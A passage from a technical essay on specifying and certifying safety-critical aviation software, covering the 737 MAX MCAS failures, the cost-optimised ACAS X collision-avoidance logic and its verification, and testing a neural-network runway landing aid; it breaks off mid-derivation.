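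| Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised | The Lion Air accident crew never began the procedure, and the Ethiopian crew apparently reversed its main step |

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, faster than Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the electric trim until MCAS had finished its ten-second movement. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back would have interrupted a nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had to disable that feature while MCAS was active. The movement also stopped and started, unlike the runaway stabiliser that pilots had trained for. The crews may not have heard the trim wheel turning over the rattle of the stick shaker.

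A realistic specification of MCAS would have needed to cover what the pilots could see and hear, what they knew, and which of several checklists they would reach for first. Reaction time is only a small part of this. Testing MCAS against such a specification would have meant reproducing the sensor failure and all its consequences in the simulator, with airline pilots who did not know what was coming.

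### How the description fell behind

Boeing kept the software requirements for MCAS in lettered revisions. Revision C contained only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing saw no need to update the safety assessment because it had concluded that high speed remained the critical case.

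MCAS made another analysis out of date. Boeing had studied combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading, and rated this potentially catastrophic but too improbable to matter. With MCAS, a single false reading could be dangerous, but Boeing did not revisit the analysis, which already contained a catastrophic case for these sensors. Certification rules made this omission easier because, for a new version of an existing aircraft, they focus on what has changed and what the change affects. The sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, but their errors could affect MCAS.

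According to KNKT, Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about MCAS's greater authority before the certification flights and updated a system description that it gave to the agency. But it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also describes information reaching "disconnected groups" in fragments. Its members believe that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a separate study of MCAS, which used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how heavy the column felt. They think such a study would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that the column controls.

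The FAA had also handed much of the work back to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf, and it eventually delegated the safety documents related to MCAS. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing who did such work. The panel did not object to delegation in principle, but found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

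Pilots knew the least about MCAS. A draft of their operating manual described it, but Boeing proposed removing the description in March 2016, around the time it expanded MCAS. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed, though nobody formally recorded the reasons. The FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand MCAS, so it could not judge what pilots needed to learn. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

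### Where the investigators differ

The NTSB's evidence mainly supports the explanation that Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond. The board notes that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models, so the board asked the FAA to have other manufacturers' assessments checked too. If that explanation is right, a company that disclosed everything could still have made the same mistake.

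The Joint Authorities Technical Review and KNKT provide more evidence that the specification was incomplete. MCAS had no defined response to disagreement between two sensors, and no limit on how far repeated activations could move the stabiliser. Under the Overarching Properties, this was a failure of Intent, because the written behaviour was wrong for a situation the aircraft would meet. This failure is hard to separate from the assumption about pilots, because Boeing effectively relied on the pilot, as part of the system, to handle a false reading.

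Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure make the strongest charge of concealment in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written after an 18-month investigation. They accuse Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots. They also blame faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to the company. Republicans on the committee called the findings partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. KNKT's account of the manual only partly supports the concealment charge, since pilots did not learn of MCAS but the FAA knew that Boeing was leaving it out.

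Better disclosure would have given more people a chance to find the problem, but it might not have been enough. The FAA's own guidance contained the assumption that pilots would promptly trim away the force, so someone reading the documents would also have had to question that assumption.

KNKT also identified failures outside Boeing and the FAA. A repair shop had probably misaligned the Lion Air sensor, the airline's contractor could not show that it had tested the sensor properly after installing it, and the previous crew did not report that the stick shaker had activated. In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and the false sensor reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, and it criticised the Ethiopian investigators for writing too little about how the crew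 managed the emergency.

### The redesigned function

The FAA's (2022) summary of its review before the MAX returned to service lists three safety issues with MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser. Boeing changed the software to address each one. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than a set amount. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. The software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone. Boeing also made the flight computers check each other's stabiliser commands, and restored the message that tells pilots when the sensors disagree.

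The last limit matters most for testing because engineers can check whether the elevator can overcome the stabiliser in every flight condition without having to predict how quickly a pilot will diagnose the fault. Comparing the sensors is a weaker safeguard because it cannot detect an error that both sensors share.

The FAA flew the revised aircraft in the summer of 2020. That September, airline crews of varying experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the proposed procedures and training in a simulator. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a separate evaluation of the redesign by an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had designed the original aircraft to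 avoid.

### Changes to the law and the safety rule

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the intended function and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also required the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner. They must assess the effects on the whole aircraft, use realistic pilot response times, and repeat the assessment after each further significant change. Such rules would have applied to MCAS in March 2016.

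The Act set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying aircraft that lack a modern crew-alerting system, as the MAX does. Congress then exempted the versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add a third, calculated source of angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Within three years of the FAA's approval of the largest version, the 737-10, airlines must fit both to MAXs already in service.

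The general rule on system safety, section 25.1309, took longer to change. An advisory group had recommended a revision in the early 2000s, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the delay let manufacturers rely on "geriatric guidance". The FAA adopted the revision in 2024, and it is now in force. It requires aircraft to give crews timely information about unsafe conditions and to minimise errors that could create further hazards. Neither the revised rule nor the Act specifies how many seconds a pilot needs to respond, so manufacturers and the FAA still have to decide what is realistic for each failure.

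## ACAS X: collision avoidance specified by costs instead of rules

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to succeed TCAS II, which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II by hand, but for ACAS X the FAA had a computer derive the behaviour from penalties for bad outcomes. This also differs from MCAS, whose behaviour Boeing's engineers specified directly and incorrectly.

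### TCAS II and its rules

Congress made TCAS compulsory in the United States after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. The system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS then chooses an instruction for the pilot, called a resolution advisory. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both figures are small, it models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest climb or descent rate that gives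 enough.

Engineers added rules to this outline for handling noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once, and for strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory. Nobody can now say why some of those rules are there. Even small revisions take a long time. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

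On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS met over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. Engineers later added a rule for it, but that rule did not cover situations nobody had yet thought of.

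TCAS also alerts when nothing is wrong. More than 80% of its recorded alerts in busy American airspace occurred during normal operations. About half of all alerts came from aircraft legally passing 500 feet above or below each other while their pilots kept apart by sight. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, alerts are so frequent that pilots often switch the advisories off, as Smith (2013) notes in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*. The FAA expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would increase unnecessary alerts, and in 2009 it began formal research on a replacement.

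### Advice computed from costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. A state describes the encounter at one moment, including the aircraft's relative positions, their speeds and any advisory in force. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, allowing for pilots who respond late and intruders that change course. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one.

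The computer looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state:

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The computer uses dynamic programming: it starts at the moment of a potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This accounts for every possible sequence of events without listing each one.

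Suppose a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 100. The computer is filling in the entry for an aircraft that is climbing slightly towards an intruder at nearly the same altitude. An instruction to climb leaves a 1% chance of a near collision. An instruction to descend leaves a 4% chance, because the aircraft first has to stop climbing. If the system waits, there is a 70% chance that the two aircraft will drift apart and need no alert. In the other 30% of cases, the system has to alert late, and the chance of a near collision is then 5%.

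| Action now | Chance of an alert | Chance of a near collision | Expected cost if an alert costs 100 | Expected cost if an alert costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 100% | 1% | 200 | 150 |
| Descend | 100% | 4% | 500 | 450 |
| Wait | 30% | 1.5% | 180 | 165 |

At 100 per alert, the best action is to wait, while at 50 it is to tell the pilot to climb. Whoever chose 100 over 50 accepted an extra half a percentage point of near-collision risk in this state in return for fewer alerts, even though no engineer wrote a rule about waiting. A simplified version of ACAS X did wait in some encounters between aircraft at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

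The real problem may need as many as 10 million states. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes, producing a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X uses the table once a second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it looks up a set of possible positions and speeds, weighted by likelihood, instead of a single estimate.

### What the designers still have to specify

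Under the Overarching Properties, ACAS X has a defined intended behaviour at two levels. For a company that builds the equipment, the definition is the table, which is an unusually complete specification. Testers can compare the equipment's output with it entry by entry, so Correctness is easier to check than for most software. For the people who produce the table, the definition is the costs and probabilities, and Intent depends on whether these lead to good advice.

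The earliest of the nine ACAS X versions that Holland and colleagues describe reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team ended such sequences by raising the cost of a first reversal and making the cost of any further reversal infinite.

The team gave a second reversal an infinite cost because pilots would not accept one. Taken literally, this cost means that a collision is preferable to a second reversal, but the team did not have to believe that to use it. It changed other costs for similar reasons. The final costs are therefore a poor guide to how much harm anyone thinks each outcome does, and the standard for accepting the system had to come from elsewhere.

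### Millions of simulated encounters

The development team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, much as a 510(k) applicant compares a device with one already on the market. The team therefore did not have to decide how safe a collision-avoidance system should be in absolute terms.

Flying both systems and counting collisions was out of the question. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 100 million flight hours, so by the rule of three even a clean record would need 300 million hours to show that a new system was no worse. The team instead used an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other. Researchers had built it from nine months of American radar recordings. It can generate millions of artificial encounters,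 in which the team simulated TCAS and ACAS X on identical flight paths. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it does more harm than good. The team separately counted the near collisions that the system failed to prevent and those it caused in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The team also used a European encounter model. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe stress tests with rare, difficult encounters and simulated procedures in which a pilot or controller makes a mistake.

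The tests had to measure nuisance as well as safety. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation observes that a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory keep every aircraft apart. The team therefore replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded in 21 busy terminal areas and counted all alerts, alerts that made a pilot climb or descend, reversals, and advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow. The team also used these counts to measure disruption to air traffic control.

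Specialists then examined hundreds of encounters one by one. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had made the first advisory unsafe by manoeuvring after it was issued. Otherwise, the first advisory should have been different. Their judgement served as the test oracle for behaviour that the risk ratio could not measure. Pilots also flew a cockpit simulator to check whether alerts came at a suitable time and lasted long enough.

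After each round, the team ranked the faults it had found, changed the costs and computed a new table. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often. The team added a cost that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one, and later versions replaced many of those climb and descend instructions with advice to level off. The team completed nine rounds in fifteen months.

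The FAA scheduled a flight test for August 2013, with twelve scenarios from current and planned traffic procedures and some scripted conflicts. The test could check the hardware, the simulations and the crews' reactions, but a few staged encounters could not measure collision risk.

### Results against TCAS II

Holland and colleagues report these results for the ninth version, using the same sensors for both systems:

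| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48% against 3.60% |
| Part of the risk ratio due to induced near collisions | 0.81% against 1.62% |
| All alerts | 59% fewer in the summary, 50% fewer in the text |
| Alerts requiring a climb or descent | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer in the summary, 68% fewer in the text |
| Advisories to cross altitudes | 53% fewer |
| Advisories strengthened later | 6% more |

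For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system on board, about 36 happen with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. More than half of those 15 are induced. ACAS X strengthens advisories more often than TCAS because it is designed to start with the least disruptive advice and strengthen it only if the aircraft keep converging.

With millions of encounters, chance has little effect on the risk ratio, but the choice of encounters and assumptions can change it a lot. Kochenderfer and colleagues had published a risk ratio of 8.96% for TCAS a year earlier, about two and a half times the later figure. The comparison between the two systems changed less. ACAS X had roughly half the risk of TCAS in the earlier evaluation and about two-fifths in the later one.

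The comparison of alert rates is biased in favour of ACAS X. The encounters were recorded because TCAS had issued an alert, so they include cases where only TCAS alerts but almost none where only ACAS X would. The models of particular procedures partly correct for this. In 2012 they showed ACAS X issuing 2,783 more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, an increase of over a third. This happened because the designers had left such approaches out of the model used for optimisation. They responded with a separate table, ACAS Xo, which a crew can apply to a chosen aircraft on the neighbouring approach while the ordinary table covers all other traffic.

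ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and ACAS Xo now share a standard, RTCA's DO-385, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018), which is 1,366 pages long. A companion standard, DO-386, covers ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft.

### Checking the table by proof

Simulation tests the situations that are likely under an encounter model. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead checked the advice at almost every point in the table. The FAA paid for the work, and the researchers collaborated closely with the ACAS X team, but their criterion for safe advice was independent of the table and its costs because they derived it from the physics of flight.

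For each advisory, the researchers worked out a safe region, the positions and speeds from which a near collision cannot happen if the pilot complies. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, the slowest compliant response traces a curve until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then a straight line. The researchers surrounded every point on this path with a disc 500 feet in radius, extending 100 feet up and down. An intruder that stays below or to the side of all these discs is safe, since the pilot may climb faster than advised but not slower. Using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, they proved that aircraft cannot have a near collision as long as the system issues each advisory only when the aircraft are in its safe region.

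This reduced the check at each point to simple arithmetic, and they repeated it at 648.6 billion points. They assumed that pilots respond after three seconds. At 97.7% of the points, either the table's advice was safe or no safe advice existed. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the advice could lead to a near collision even though a safe alternative existed.

In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both continue, they will have passed through each other's altitude by then and be about 1,000 feet apart. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart. The researchers traced the fault mainly to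 the way the table estimated horizontal timing, and the ACAS X team began improving it.

The 2.3% figure gives every point equal weight, however rarely aircraft reach it, so it does not measure how often ACAS X gives bad advice. One published counterexample involves an aircraft climbing at 10,000 feet a minute. The model also assumes that both aircraft fly straight, that the sensors are perfect, that the intruder has no collision-avoidance system and that the pilot follows the same advisory forever. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the method to accept an advisory if a later one can still make the encounter safe.

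The assumptions can also cause an analysis to miss faults. The 2015 analysis covered only the points stored in the table, but in flight ACAS X blends the values of neighbouring points, which can produce an advisory that none of those points would give on its own. The analysis also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other equipped aircraft.

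Still, the exercise found a specific error that more than a year of tuning against simulated traffic had not removed. This was possible because a near collision has an agreed geometric definition. The researchers had no comparable definition of a needless alert, so they could not prove anything about whether the system avoids such alerts, which was the other half of the designers' aim. They discussed with the ACAS X team how to use the safe regions in the product, for example by attaching a prohibitive cost to advice outside them or by replacing such advice in flight.

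### Neural networks in place of the table

Some researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table using less memory and computing time. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) credits Julian and Kochenderfer with this idea and lists several attempts to verify the networks. The networks are easier to test than the runway detector because the table gives the right answer for every stored point. Between those points, however, a network may give contradictory advice in small regions that sampled test cases miss.

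*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a check on a neural network version of ACAS Xu. Engineers specified that each alerting region must be uniform and free of inconsistent alerts, and gave this property to a solver. The solver searches for an input that violates the property. If it finishes without finding one, it has proved that none exists. The guidance adds that engineers must also show that the mathematical model they verify validly represents the network and its surroundings. A network can pass this check and still reproduce every mistake in the original table. Engineers who cannot prove enough about a network can also fly it with a monitor that can override its output.

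### Pilots and traffic outside the model

The acceptance method for ACAS X needs an agreed measure of harm and a credible model of encounters. For the measure, it could use the risk ratio, which was already the internationally accepted one for collision-avoidance systems. A credible encounter model is harder to obtain because it includes the pilots.

Early versions of the optimisation assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots respond differently. The designers later gave the optimiser a range of response delays, but Holland and colleagues still used a standard pilot model to compare the two systems and left tests with more varied pilots for later. Morast (2026), arguing for better cockpit traffic displays in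 *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded to advisories weakly or incorrectly. If that is typical, both published risk ratios are probably too low, and the advantage of ACAS X might be larger or smaller than reported. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. In ACAS X, the assumption is at least an explicit set of probabilities, which engineers can change before computing a new table.

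Traffic can change too. The American encounter model describes how aircraft with transponders flew during nine particular months. Drones climb and turn differently, rely on other sensors, and must avoid aircraft without transponders. Engineers can compute a table for drones quickly, but they also need a new encounter model to test it with. Because no radar archive exists for future traffic, they have to predict how drones will fly. If that prediction is wrong, the table and the test will share the same error, so the test will not reveal it.

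The costs chosen for airliners may not suit drones either. ACAS Xa penalises reversals heavily, largely because they confuse pilots, which matters less if a drone follows its advisories automatically. Two small drones passing 400 feet apart at the same height would count as a near mid-air collision under the airliner definition, though few people would consider it dangerous. The FAA programme has dealt with such differences by developing separate versions. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a summary from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists ACAS sXu for small drones and ACAS Xr for helicopters and urban air taxis, besides the versions for airliners and large drones. Each version has a narrower declared use than "avoid collisions", so its designers can choose costs and encounters that suit that use.

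### Deployment in 2026

Jeannin and colleagues expected airliners to be using ACAS X by about 2020, but American rules still did not require it in early 2026. The subject had become more urgent after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, but it does not issue its higher-level alerts close to the ground. The helicopter had no integrated traffic-alerting system. Investigators said that ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr could have significantly reduced the risk, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

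In February 2026 the NTSB asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new airliners and to have airlines retrofit existing ones. It also wanted helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr, which did not yet have a published standard. Finally, it asked the FAA to consider lowering the altitudes below which ACAS Xa withholds alerts. Crews flying below those altitudes cannot benefit from the table's advice, however well the designers optimise it.

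A House bill would have asked a committee of industry and labour representatives to consider whether to require ACAS Xa. The NTSB objected to being left off the committee, and its staff feared that the bill's detailed conditions would hinder the system's introduction. In December 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed to require ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, by the end of 2031. Daleo (2026) reports in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the accident were still open.

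## A neural network that guides landings, and Europe's rules for learned functions

A near collision has a geometric definition, so researchers could prove that some of ACAS X's advice was unsafe. There is no such definition of a runway in a camera image, so a neural network that must find runways needs a different kind of acceptance test. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, has worked on such a test with European and American regulators, using its own landing aid as the example.

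Daedalean, the landing aid's developer, first studied it with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in a project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Their second project, on a network that spots other aircraft, ended in May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives the current version of its results. From September 2020 to September 2021, partly alongside the second project, the FAA sponsored a study of the landing aid that included test flights. Daedalean's engineers wrote the report on that study, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), so the developer was describing its own product.

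The landing aid takes six pictures a second with a forward-facing camera. One network finds the runway, and ordinary software cuts out the part of the picture around it. A second network then estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the picture, such as the angle between its edges. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's real width, which comes from a database. A filter smooths the results from one picture to the next.

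The aid could advise a pilot or steer an autopilot. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance given without warning as a major failure (software Level C) if it goes to a pilot, and as catastrophic (Level A) if the aircraft has no pilot. The milder rating assumes that a pilot who looks out of the window will notice when guidance that seems correct on the display is wrong. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots with MCAS, though a pilot landing in daylight can at least see the runway.

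### Why "recognise the runway" cannot become code

One of the team's sample requirements is that the second network must process an image in less than 5 milliseconds. Engineers can divide that time among the parts of the program, trace each part to code and measure it. Another is that the network must output the geometry of a runway in the image. Nobody knows how to divide this requirement into smaller ones that a programmer could implement.

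A team writing rules by hand to recognise a runway might start with two straight edges that converge towards the horizon and a set of markings across the near end. But trees can hide a runway's corners, and taxiways have straight edges too. During the test flights, the prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends. The team could add a rule to exclude rivers, then others for roads and canals, but it would never know when the list was complete. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from an Airbus project with the same aim, calls hand-written vision rules "too brittle in unconstrained environments". Balduzzi and colleagues accept that people can write such programs, but not ones accurate enough for landing.

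The second network consists of four networks of the same design, and the software combines their outputs. Each has about 2.25 million weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement, so the chain of requirements that DO-178C demands stops at a one-sentence requirement. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledges that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next.

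The CoDANN projects instead proposed learning assurance, a planned process for controlling the data and the training so that the network's measured performance will carry over to images it has never seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance turns this into a W. Developers go down from requirements to data and a trained model, then verify the model on their own computers. Next, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

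### Declaring where the network should work

The first step is to define the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions within which the system is meant to work. Balduzzi and colleagues set these limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Vertical approach angle | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation | Up to 5° |
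| Angle between camera and runway direction | Up to 30° |
| Pitch and roll | Up to 20° and 30° |
| Light | Daytime, with the sun more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Season | Any |
| Runway | In use, hard surface, visible markings, listed in the aircraft's database |

The domain replaces part of the missing specification. The developers have to specify from where, in what light and on what kind of surface the network must recognise a runway, but they don't have to specify what a runway looks like. A tester can check most of these limits without knowing anything about the network.

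The team then turned the domain into requirements for the data. Some repeat the limits on distance and angle. Others require image brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5, on the team's scales. The team also listed features that should vary across the data, including weather, the sun's direction, the runway's length and width, the surrounding terrain and the presence of parallel runways.

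### Checking that the data cover the domain

The developers collected more than 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States and added about 30,000 synthetic ones. People marked the runway in every real image, which took about 20 seconds per image and about 1,100 hours in total. Inspectors checked a sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch, but not correct it. This kept the people who produced the labels separate from those who used them.

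To measure coverage, the team divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals. This produced 1,000 boxes, of which about 700 contained at least one image. Many of the empty boxes represented dangerous situations, such as a steep approach from far to one side, which are hard to photograph because pilots avoid them. The data also included too few images in bad weather and had gaps for desert surroundings and runways more than 50 metres wide. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data were not complete enough.

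A box counts as covered even if it contains only one image. A thousand boxes correspond to only three parameters with ten intervals each. Dividing all six parameters of position and orientation into ten intervals would have produced a million boxes, and 200,000 images could have filled at most a fifth of them. Adding weather, season and terrain would multiply the number of boxes again.

Synthetic images and altered copies of real ones can fill some gaps, but both can introduce errors. The developers rotated training images at random so that the network would cope with a banked aircraft. Real aircraft usually approach with their wings level, and on images of level approaches the network showed a slight systematic error in the height of the point where the runway's edges would meet. Learning assurance requires data to cover the operating conditions and to match how often they occur. The training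 data covered level flight but did not match its frequency.

### Error limits and held-out images

The process requires developers to set error limits before training. Balduzzi and colleagues list the quantities that need limits, including false detections per flight hour, the delay before the system finds a runway, and the precision of its guidance. They publish no target values, so readers cannot tell from the results whether the system would have passed.

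Developers also need three separate sets of images: one to train the network, one to compare versions of it, and a test set used only to evaluate the final version. The team did without a labelled test set because of the cost and because the product was still in design, so it reported results on the second set. These results are likely to be somewhat optimistic, since developers choose the version that does best on those images.

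Comparing different groups of held-out images is still useful. The figures below come from 275 passes through the training data. The first column covers images the team set aside at random from the training flights, and the second covers runways the network had never seen.

| Measure | Random images from training flights | Runways never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) error in the angle between the runway's edges | 0.4° | 1.7° |
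| Error in that angle exceeded in 5% of images | 1.8° | 6.6° |
| Typical (median) error in locating the near end of the runway | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels |
| Error in locating the near end exceeded in 5% of images | 18.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |
| Near-end errors within the network's stated standard deviation (about 68% expected) | 76% | 27% |

Random selection of test images makes the network look much better than it is, because a test image may come from a fraction of a second before or after a training image and be nearly identical to it. A fair test has to keep whole runways out of the training data. The network also outputs an uncertainty for each estimate, but on new runways its errors were usually larger than that uncertainty, as the last row shows. Balduzzi and colleagues think the network had memorised some features of the training runways, and they recommend more varied data, a simpler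 network or more alteration of the training images.

They also examined the worst errors one by one. Some came from very distant runways, where the edges look nearly parallel and a small error in the angle matters a lot. Others came from images taken just before the aircraft crossed the start of the runway, which were outside the declared domain. In one example, the network was right because the image had been labelled incorrectly by a person.

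### The flight tests

On 31 March 2021, the team flew the prototype in Florida in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. The FAA sent observers. The aircraft made eighteen approaches over two flights, not counting the landing at the end of each flight. Four were to a runway that the team had photographed on 25 earlier approaches, seven to a runway it had photographed on two, and seven to runways at Vero Beach that were new to the network. Some approaches were routine. On others, the pilot turned sharply or flew with the sun in the camera's view. The later approaches took place around and after sunset.

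The team compared the guidance with GPS, which it assumed to be accurate to about 10 metres. On the first approach, the system found the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS path for most of the descent. It also worked on all three approaches to one of the unseen Vero Beach runways, despite severe glare.

Sharp turns sometimes made the system lose the runway for a few seconds, because the prototype's computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. On another approach, the system underestimated distance and height because the database gave a slightly wrong runway width. Both estimates are proportional to that width, so if the database says 30 metres and the runway is 32 metres wide, every distance comes out about 6% too short, even if the network is perfectly accurate.

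As the light faded, the system detected the runway later. It still did so from more than a nautical mile away on every landing except the last, when it did not detect the runway at all. FAA pilots reported that in evening conditions they could see the runway when the system could not detect it. Much of this happened outside the declared domain and so did not breach the requirements. But a pilot who can still see the runway may not realise that the system has reached its limit.

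Balduzzi and colleagues give different accounts of two failed approaches at Vero Beach. In the main text, they write that several runways came into view, and the system detected that its estimates were too uncertain and gave no guidance. In an appendix that numbers the flights differently, they write that on two Vero Beach approaches the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. They add that the component for detecting unfamiliar images would easily have prevented this, but it was unfinished and switched off during the flights.

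Even eighteen flawless approaches would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%, so the flights could not have shown that the system was safe. The flights were more useful for finding causes of failure that the image tests could not have exposed, such as the slow computer and the faulty database entry.

### Bounding the gap between test and service

Learning assurance aims to support a statement about images that nobody has tested. Let E_test be the average error on the test images, and E_service the average error on all images that the system will encounter in use. A generalisation bound has the form:

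P( |E_service − E_test| < ε ) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the developers will accept, and δ is the chance that they drew a misleading test set. Bounds derived from the size and structure of a network are usually too weak to help. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for image recognition where the measured accuracy was 65%.

They therefore used the test results themselves. They divided each error by the uncertainty the network had stated for it, and assumed that the results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For the very small δ they chose, the gap is then:

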